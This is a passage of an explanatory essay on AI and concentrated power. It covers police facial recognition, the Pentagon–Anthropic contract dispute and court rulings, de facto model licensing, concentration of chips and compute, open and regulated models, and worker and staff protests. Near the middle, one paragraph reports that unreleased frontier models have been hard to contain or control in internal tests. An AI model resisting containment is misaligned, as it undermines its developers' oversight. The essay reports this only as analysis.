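|---|---|---|
| False alarms among white people | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| False alarms among Black people | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| White people wrongly flagged | 40 | 4 |
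| Black people wrongly flagged | 100 | 1 |
| Organisers found | 70 | 99 |
| People stopped for each organiser found | 3 | About 1 |

The new software treats both groups equally, and 135 fewer innocent people are stopped. It also finds nearly every organiser, with half as many stops. An auditor who looked only for bias would correctly find none and approve the software.

London's Metropolitan Police use something close to the new software. They scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, which led to 962 arrests and ten recorded false alerts. Eight of the ten were for Black people, but ten cases are too few to show much about bias. The larger change is that the police can now check thousands of passers-by for each arrest, which they could never have done by asking for identity papers.

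The people who operate the software also set how close a match must be. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that British police leaders had raised the similarity score required for a match in searches of a national database, after tests found bias. The change reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. The leaders reversed it because police forces complained that they were losing leads.

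### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for some purposes that were off limits to ordinary customers, such as offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

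Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human supervision, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department.

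On 24 February 2026 he gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth's order was potentially much more damaging than losing the department's own contracts, because many large American companies sell to the military. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

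### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Whom the law covers | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so that it stops working |
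| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it.

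The appeals court judges answered this last point by reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the military can't keep using old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They assumed the company meant well but held that its motives didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for deception and sabotage, not for a supplier that states its restrictions openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

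The difference between the laws explains part of the disagreement. The appeals court said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. The appeals court and Lin disagreed more directly about free speech, and a higher court may eventually have to settle that question.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects it to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed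 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile, the department added ChatGPT and Grok to its AI portal on 31 August, alongside Google's Gemini. In early October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude, which had analysed intelligence data inside Maven, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The department had planned to stop using it by the end of August but was late because Claude was part of so many systems, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). For now, one designation is void and the other is in force. Lin's ruling also blocks Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

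### Who decides when a model is released

The government has also gained influence over models it isn't buying. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing system. Just Security points out that it couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, under either an existing law or a new one.

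On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans, probably because it could not easily check every user's nationality. The government let the models return on 1 July. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI added that this should not become the long-term default.

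Officials had a serious reason to be cautious, because models of this kind are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who suspected that officials were less worried about the model than eager to continue their feud with Anthropic. Officials' treatment of OpenAI counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded more broadly that the policy applied to the whole industry. In October, an analysis in *Lawfare* also called the result a de facto licensing system.

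Under an open licensing system, a company would at least know what it had to do and could appeal. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The James Madison Institute worries that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, perhaps for the public good at first and later to restrict speech. A company that had just refused a demand from the Pentagon would have particular reason to worry, since its next model might need the same administration's approval.

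### Does the state check companies, or gain from them?

These events may reassure people who fear that AI companies will become more powerful than governments. The American government removed Anthropic's best models from sale almost at once and replaced the company as a military supplier within eight months. The delay in removing Claude suggests that Anthropic had some leverage, but not enough to get its terms. Once the department had other suppliers, Anthropic was in a weak position, like the claims handler whose employer can manage without her.

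*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the democratic argument for the department, which is that a company may criticise the government and decline its business but shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of technology the armed forces depend on. Lazar's objection to Google and Apple supports this argument. If elected authorities should have decided how contact tracing worked, they should presumably also decide how the army fights. A future company executive might also restrict the military for much worse reasons than Amodei's.

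The other reading is that the state defeated one of the few actors that had tried to limit what it could do with AI. The surveillance restriction covered the government's monitoring of its own citizens, who under "all lawful uses" have only the protections the law provides. American agencies already buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analyzing such data on millions of people once took more analysts than any agency had. AI could make it routine without any change in the law.

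Both readings fit the facts, because they concern different relationships. The government clearly has power over American AI companies. Whether anyone has enough power over the government depends on courts, legislators and voters, whose record is mixed. A judge struck down the broadest sanctions despite the president's explicit wishes. But Congress has not decided how far the military may use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the question was settled in a contract negotiation. The second reading deserves more weight if the chance of an AI-enabled coup depends mainly on heads of government, as the 2026 Forethought estimates suggest, than if it depends mainly on company executives.

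### The case for state use, and whether rules work

States also use these tools for things that most people want. The Metropolitan Police say live facial recognition has helped them find people wanted for rape, as well as sex offenders breaking their release conditions. A democracy may need military AI to survive if its enemies use it, and its citizens would lose much more control in a successful invasion than through their own army's use of AI.

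Monitoring can also help people whom the state would otherwise overlook. During the pandemic, Togo's government used machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone records to choose which poor people would receive emergency payments. Emily Aiken and colleagues found in 2022 that this method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than choosing by region, the government's alternative. The same phone records could show who had attended a protest, so a country that wants to use them for aid has to restrict their other uses by law.

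Written rules alone have often failed to restrain police use of facial recognition. The *Washington Post* found that 15 American police departments had arrested people after facial recognition matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own policies. It had earlier found that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which restrict the technology, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

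Rules that outsiders can enforce look more promising. Williams sued Detroit, and in a 2024 settlement the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone, and to review earlier cases in which they had used a match to obtain a warrant. The European Union's AI Act generally requires a judge or independent authority to approve live facial recognition by police in public places, and limits it to purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. However, the act doesn't apply to military or national security uses, which matter most for a takeover of the state.

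Those uses are also the hardest for outsiders to see. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the military agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Even if Anthropic had won the argument over its contract, it would probably have learned of a violation only through a report from someone inside the government, because it had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

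## Is control of chips and models concentrated, and would spreading it be safer?

The Pentagon could stop using Claude because other companies sold similar models. AI developers have less choice when they need chips. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Google, Microsoft and a few other technology companies buy most of the chips and install them in data centres. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, use a parent company's data centres or rent someone else's. They sell their models through their own apps, such as ChatGPT, or through other companies' products.

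Researchers use the word compute for the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

| Layer | Largest actors | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | 83% of sales by value, over 60% by computing power |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | About 90% |
| Ownership of AI chips | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 71% |
| Use of AI chips | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI | Probably under half |
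| Sharing of open models | Hugging Face | No reliable figure, but it hosts over 3 million models |

### Three figures, one of them wrong

Stead and Hobbs cite three figures to show how concentrated this infrastructure is. The first is Nvidia's 83 per cent share of AI chip sales by value in early 2026. This is plausible, since SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand* gives a range of about 70 to 86 per cent, depending on what analysts count. Nvidia's share is smaller when measured by computing power. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) puts it at just over 60 per cent, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

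Prices explain much of the difference between the 83 and 60 per cent figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's own chips at what Google pays its suppliers. Nvidia reports that it keeps about 75 per cent of its revenue after direct production costs. If the two figures covered the same chips, a unit of computing power from Nvidia would cost about three times as much as one from the other designers. The 83 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to what Nvidia can charge, and the 60 per cent figure is a better guide to how much of the world's AI runs on its chips.

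The TSMC figure of about 90 per cent depends on which chips count as advanced. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced category of processor, and South Korea had the rest. That estimate covers Taiwan as a whole rather than TSMC, which has since opened a factory in Arizona. About 90 per cent is a reasonable rough figure for the chips that matter for AI, but it would be far too high for chips in general.

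The third figure is wrong. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI estimates that the three had about 55 per cent at the end of 2025. Adding Meta and Oracle brings the share to 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent for the same five companies in early 2024. The mistake may have begun with a newsletter in which Epoch AI wrote that five companies controlled "about two-thirds". Over half the world's AI compute is still a lot for three companies, but Meta and Oracle are large enough to matter to a developer looking for another supplier.

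### Working out a concentration index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, they square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a hundred firms with 1 per cent each together score 100. Squaring makes one large firm count for more than several small ones with the same total share.

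Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the power of an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in 2023 and 2024. Companies had sold about 20 million of these units by the end of 2025. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google as owning about 5 million, and longform.social reproduces Epoch's figures for the other four.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
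|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| Everyone else | 5.75 million | 28.75% | 0 to 139 |

The last row depends on how many owners share the remaining chips. Thousands of tiny owners would add almost nothing. Oracle is the fifth-largest owner, so none of the remaining owners should have more than about 5 per cent, and five owners of that size plus one slightly smaller would add 139 points. The index is therefore between about 1,240 and 1,380. American merger guidelines from 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so the ownership of AI chips is below that threshold. Chip design is far above it, because Nvidia's share alone contributes 6,889 points by value, or 3,600 by computing power.

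### Why a large share is not the same as power

An HHI depends on how the analyst defines the market. Meta has no cloud business, and Google needs many of its chips for its own models, search engine and advertising. A start-up that wants to rent 100,000 chips next month therefore has fewer potential suppliers than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* states that it tracks who owns chips, not who uses them.

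Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The margins of error are wide enough that DeepMind may have been ahead. OpenAI serves around a billion people but owns very little of the hardware it uses. Anthropic rents from Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude, and uses a data centre called Colossus 1 that, according to Epoch AI, belongs to SpaceXAI, another competitor. If either company declined to renew its contract, Anthropic could have trouble finding enough chips elsewhere. But that company would lose a large customer, and Google owns part of Anthropic.

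Bargaining power depends largely on what each side could do without the other, as it did for the insurance claims handler negotiating her pay. In the quarter to October 2026, large cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so Nvidia could not easily withstand losing several of them. Google is in the strongest position because almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents come from chips it designed itself. ASML, by contrast, receives a small part of what the world spends on AI, but nobody could make the most advanced chips without it.

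The index also treats firms as independent, so two firms count as separate rivals even if one has invested in the other, supplies its chips and can see its plans.

### What competition authorities have found

Investments like these worry competition authorities. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies received some combination of revenue shares, consultation rights and exclusive rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. An investor could therefore gain a customer and inside knowledge of a competitor, while making it harder for the developer to switch cloud providers.

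These deals can also be hard to challenge. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided it couldn't investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft and now also rents computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave.

The US Justice Department is asking similar questions about Nvidia. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a long-running investigation of Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other firms and whether it pressured chip buyers. Officials are also reportedly examining whether Nvidia structured a $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives but did not buy the company.

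Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers share open models, and officials want to know whether the deal would let Nvidia control how AI models reach their users. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang promised that developers could go on using any model, cloud or chip. Those promises would matter most if Nvidia later faced a serious competitor, because as the site's owner it could make rival chips slightly harder to use without banning them. Whether Nvidia keeps them also depends on who runs it, and by November it had an interim chief executive. A regulator could make the promises binding as a condition of the deal.

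The main issue in Britain is self-preferencing, where a company uses one product to favour another of its own. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority announced strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*, the CMA found in 2025 that Microsoft's licensing may make its software more expensive on rival clouds than on its own cloud, Azure. A firm that needs Windows servers then has a reason to choose Azure even if another cloud is better. On 16 October 2026 the CMA (2026) proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA set rules for the company. In March it had decided not to open the same kind of investigation into Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services for now, which Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls a surprise. Both companies offered changes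 instead, but the CMA said in October that they could do more.

The European Union has gone further on cloud services. In June, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It reasoned that they were an important gateway between businesses and customers, so it was judging dependence as well as size. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission had drafted a final decision.

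None of these American, British or European inquiries has yet established that a company illegally used its position in AI chips or cloud services. Even if they all succeed, competition law can only make four cloud companies compete properly, which should lower prices and make switching easier. It gives their customers no say in what the companies build.

### A chokepoint helps inspectors and rulers

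Safety researchers have a reason to welcome having so few suppliers: inspectors could watch a handful of factories and the largest data centres, but they can't watch every programmer in the world. If a dangerous model required 100,000 chips, inspectors could use records of chip sales to identify who might be able to train it.

American export controls on chips for China are the best test of this idea so far. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen. Smugglers brought in perhaps 100,000 restricted chips in 2024, which is few compared with the millions that each large American company owns. The controls seem to have worked fairly well at limiting how many chips China has.

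The controls have worked less well at limiting what China can do. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only months behind the strongest public models. Chinese developers can rent foreign data centres, which Epoch's figure leaves out, and may also use their chips more efficiently. The controls have also given China a reason to build its own suppliers. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power there, at least on paper. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese designers of data centre chips still lag by five to ten years, so the chokepoint may last for a while.

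The same records would be useful to a ruler. An official who can stop a reckless developer from getting chips can also block a critic or supply a political ally first. Oversight of a chokepoint is therefore only as trustworthy as the limits on the overseers. There is also a military danger, because China claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips.

### Spreading AI reduces one danger and adds another

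| | If many people have powerful AI | If a few people have it |
|---|---|---|
| One group dominating everyone else | Less likely | More likely |
| Someone misusing a dangerous capability | More likely | Less likely |
| Pressure to skip safety tests | Higher, as rivals are close behind | Lower, unless another country is competing |
| Inspecting every developer | Hard | Easier, if developers can't refuse |

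A developer that is a year ahead can spend three months testing a model and still be first, but one that is only a month ahead would lose its lead. Merging a country's developers would end the race between them but not the race with foreign rivals.

In the top two rows of the table, domination depends on how far the strongest AI is ahead of everyone else's, while misuse depends more on what a model can do in absolute terms. A country's army is not much use as a defence against an attacker whose AI is three years ahead, even if the army's own AI would once have seemed good. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus is still dangerous when a better model exists, though the better one might help doctors develop a vaccine faster.

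This is why falling costs affect the two dangers differently. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million in computing today would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. A chokepoint might therefore keep a dangerous capability out of most people's hands for a few years, which would be valuable if governments used that time to prepare. But cheaper computing doesn't necessarily reduce domination, because the largest owners benefit too. A company that can afford a million AI agents this year could afford 13 million next year.

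### The case for open models

Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. When Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June, their users lost them at once, but a hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept using it. The hospital could also adapt the model to its patients' language without asking permission, and outside researchers could examine how it works. Huang argues that open weights let universities, small firms and public institutions use advanced AI without training it from scratch.

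Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it sells chips to firms that run open models. If thousands of firms stopped renting Claude and ran open models instead, Anthropic would lose influence, but Nvidia might sell more chips. Spreading control of models can therefore concentrate control of chips. Users of an open model also have no say in the next one, and its developer can stop releasing open models at any time.

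The main objection to open models is misuse. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model if it discovers a problem. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should ask how much an open model adds to what malicious people could already do with a search engine or existing software. They found too little evidence to answer this for most kinds of misuse. Their question is still the right one, but models have become far more capable since, so the answer may have changed.

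The delay of some months before open models catch up supports both sides. It prevents any company from keeping the capabilities of its public models to itself for long, but it also means that withholding a dangerous capability protects people only until an open model has it.

### The case for a few regulated developers

A regulator could require a few developers to test their models before release, report accidents and admit inspectors. Doing this for hundreds of developers in dozens of countries would be much harder. A few developers with a comfortable lead could also slow down when a test goes badly without losing that lead.

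Recent experience shows that outsiders can work inside these companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A team of six can learn a good deal about one company, but it would be far too small to monitor a thousand.

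Both companies offered this access voluntarily, and it has limits. When METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That is a serious safety reason, but the redaction also prevents the public from seeing how far ahead the company may be getting. METR still knows what was redacted, which is better than no outsider knowing.

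The need for inspectors is growing because the strongest models are no longer the ones on sale. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Withholding a model keeps it away from criminals, but it also gives a small group the exclusive access that worries Forethought. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

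Unreleased models complicate the argument that open models keep companies in check. An open model may be a few months behind Claude Fable 5.2 and much further behind the models Anthropic's researchers use internally. Outsiders can't measure that gap from market shares or public benchmarks. The gap also makes the case for limiting development to a few companies depend heavily on having inspectors who see internal models early and can do more than publish a report. At present, inspectors can warn people but have no power to stop a company from using a model.

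### The case for public compute

Governments could instead pay for data centres that universities, hospitals and charities use for their own purposes. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue broadly for such changes. They think the industry's goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people itself concentrates power, because success means investing more money in systems built by fewer people. They point out that Microsoft put $1 billion into developing GPT-3 at OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. They calculate that this was about as much capital per employee as the Soviet Union's state planning agency directed in 1975.

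They would rather fund many kinds of technology that help people work together, and give Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project as examples. They think handing out chips would not be enough if everyone used them to pursue the same goal. Their claim that this goal is unproductive is less plausible now, given how much AI systems have achieved since 2021. Their point about a few people directing enormous sums has become stronger, since OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026.

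That sum also shows how hard it would be for a public project to compete. Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI computer, has 5,448 chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. OpenAI was using about 320 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. A machine of Isambard's size can't train a rival to ChatGPT, but independent researchers can use it to test other people's models or build a tool for a disease that no company finds profitable. Such projects become cheaper every year.

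Ministers would decide who could use a public project large enough to match OpenAI, which would add to the danger from heads of government. Public ownership would spread control only if ministers could not direct the work. An independent council could perhaps allocate computing time instead, as research councils allocate grants.

### Spreading the right to refuse

The choice between concentrating control and spreading it is less stark if the power to do something is separate from the power to stop it. Launching a nuclear missile from an American silo takes more than one officer, which lets more people prevent a launch without giving anyone else a missile.

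Something similar could work for the most dangerous AI. A government could leave advanced virology models with a few developers, but require an independent evaluator, a court or a second regulator to agree before anyone removed the models' safeguards or changed whose instructions they follow. It could let ordinary models, such as translation software, spread freely.

Each additional veto can delay a useful medicine, and a company could try to have its friends appointed to the bodies that hold vetoes. Vetoes also work only if their holders know what is happening inside the company, so the terms of evaluators' access matter a lot. They would not stop a foreign developer or an open model that is already on thousands of computers.

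## Can workers and AI company staff act as a check?

Employees can informally veto what their company does, because it can't build or sell much if enough of them refuse to work. They can often act earlier than an outside evaluator could, since the engineers on a project usually know about it before the public does. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith popularised the term "countervailing power" for organised power that limits another actor's power, as when a union limits an employer's power.

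One engineer who refuses to work on a weapons contract rarely changes anything, because a colleague can take over her tasks. Collective refusal works if the employer needs the labour, replacing it would be slow or expensive, and enough people can act together. Suppose a system needs 60 of its 100 engineers to keep running, and 70 of them oppose a new contract. If 41 walked out, the system would stop. But an engineer who walks out with only five colleagues may lose her job without stopping it, so all 70 may keep working unless they know how many others would join them. Unions, petitions and open letters help them find out.

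### Writers and dockworkers

Hollywood's screenwriters met all three conditions in 2023. Studios needed new scripts, AI couldn't yet write good ones, and the Writers Guild of America (WGA) represented most of the people who could. About 11,500 writers went on strike for 148 days, and some studios suspended writers' long-term deals in response.

WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the limits on AI that the writers won. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated script to rewrite, it must treat her as the script's first writer, so it can't pay her only the lower rewrite fee. It must tell her when material comes from AI, and it can't make her use AI. Studios can still use AI scripts, but these terms remove much of the saving from using them.

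The guild had also wanted to keep writers' work out of AI systems, as August (2023) explained in *My history with AI* while he was on its negotiating committee. It won only an acknowledgement that it could still argue that training AI on writers' work is prohibited. The 2026 agreement keeps the earlier terms and adds a little. According to the WGA's summary, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild, which can ask to discuss payment for the writers, but the studio doesn't have to agree to any.

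The guild was probably in a weaker position in 2026. In its summary, it says that the industry has shrunk and has fewer jobs, and that the main goal was to rescue the writers' health fund. Screen Daily reports that 90 per cent of voters approved the deal, but only 4,738 people voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. Hollywood's actors also reached an agreement in 2026, which lets producers use AI performers only if they bring "significant additional value" over a live actor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Union leaders expect this to keep AI actors rare, but much depends on whether a lower cost counts as value.

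Dockworkers can do more damage in less time, because a port has no stockpile of finished work to sell during a strike. In October 2024, 45,000 of them stopped work on the American East and Gulf coasts. Fortune (2025) reports that after three days, employers offered a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, on condition that the two sides settled a dispute over automation by mid-January. President Biden could legally have sought a court order suspending the strike but declined to, so the dockworkers' leverage also depended on the government.

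Their contract with the employers' alliance, USMX, prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment until September 2030. The previous contract had a similar ban (S&P Global, 2023). The current ban covers only machines "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal can still use yard cranes with remote operators. One person can operate several of these cranes at once (Journal of Commerce, 2024), but the contract requires at least one operator for each new crane whenever a terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time.

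An employer that wants to introduce other new technology must first negotiate staffing with the local union. If they can't agree within 120 days, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and then it goes to an arbitrator. The union can therefore delay automation for seven months or more but can't veto it.

A terminal that breaks these rules must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. About 29 dockworkers would earn that much in a year at $63 an hour, the top rate at the end of the contract, so a terminal that broke the rules to replace 100 people could pay the penalty and still save money. The stronger deterrent is that dockworkers may stop work if a terminal breaks the rules and refuses to acknowledge it. Nearly 99 per cent of the union members who voted approved the contract, according to Supply Chain Dive (2025).

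### Data workers

AI companies need data workers too, but can easily replace any one group of them. In early 2023 Sama, which had labelled text for OpenAI, stopped moderating content for Facebook in Nairobi and said it would cut about 260 jobs. Facebook's owner, Meta, moved the work to another contractor. More than 180 moderators sued, alleging that they had been unlawfully dismissed and that the new contractor was refusing to hire them. In May, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. The moderators won the right to sue Meta in Kenya, but could not stop it from using workers elsewhere.

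Outsourcing also means that workers have to negotiate with a company that doesn't make the main decisions. In September 2025, *WIRED* reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had laid off more than 200 people who helped improve Gemini's answers. The layoffs came during a dispute over pay and conditions, and some workers said the company was retaliating against organisers. Google said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for their conditions. According to documents *WIRED* saw, GlobalLogic was also using the workers' ratings to train an AI system to do the rating itself.

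### Protests inside AI companies

Researchers and engineers at AI companies are much harder to replace than data workers, and some have used that leverage to oppose military contracts.

| Protest | Participants | Demand | Outcome | Reprisals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Over 4,000 signed a petition, about a dozen resigned | Cancel Project Maven and never build warfare technology | Google did not renew the contract | None widely reported |
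| OpenAI, November 2023 | Over 700 of about 770 employees | Reinstate Sam Altman and replace the board | Altman returned and most of the board left | None reported |
| Microsoft, 2024–25 | Over 1,000 signed a petition, and a few disrupted events | End cloud contracts with Israel's military | Microsoft cut off some services to one unit | At least eight dismissals |
| Google and OpenAI, early 2026 | Nearly 900 signed a joint letter | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Both companies accepted broad military terms | None reported |
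| Google, April 2026 | Over 600 signed, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents | Reject classified military work | Google signed the same day | None reported |

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google employees petitioned for a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to Fortune (2018). Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract or pursue similar ones, according to Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). Google had little to lose by giving way, because the contract was worth only a few million dollars and the company was competing hard for AI researchers.

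The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon still got its software. In *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, Nolan (2026) says Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, while The Next Web names Palantir. A customer may be able to switch to another supplier even when a company can't replace its staff.

OpenAI's staff won the clearest victory, though not for a public cause. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days nearly all the employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. OpenAI could not have replaced them, and they risked little by acting together because Microsoft had promised them jobs. They also had money at stake, because many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

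The board's job included restraining the chief executive for the benefit of humanity, and the staff removed that restraint. They may have been right, since the board gave them little explanation. But a chief executive who planned to misuse powerful AI could benefit from the same loyalty.

At Microsoft, the protesters were too few to disrupt the business. Some interrupted executives' speeches, and a small group occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's services in September. Smith credited the *Guardian*'s reporting. The protests may have made it more embarrassing to do nothing, but their effect is hard to separate from the report's.

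### Staff and the military in 2026

Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter in early 2026 to try to solve a coordination problem between AI companies. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, and each of Anthropic's competitors had reason to fear losing business if it refused the same terms. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that the employees asked both companies' leaders to "stand together". They argued that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

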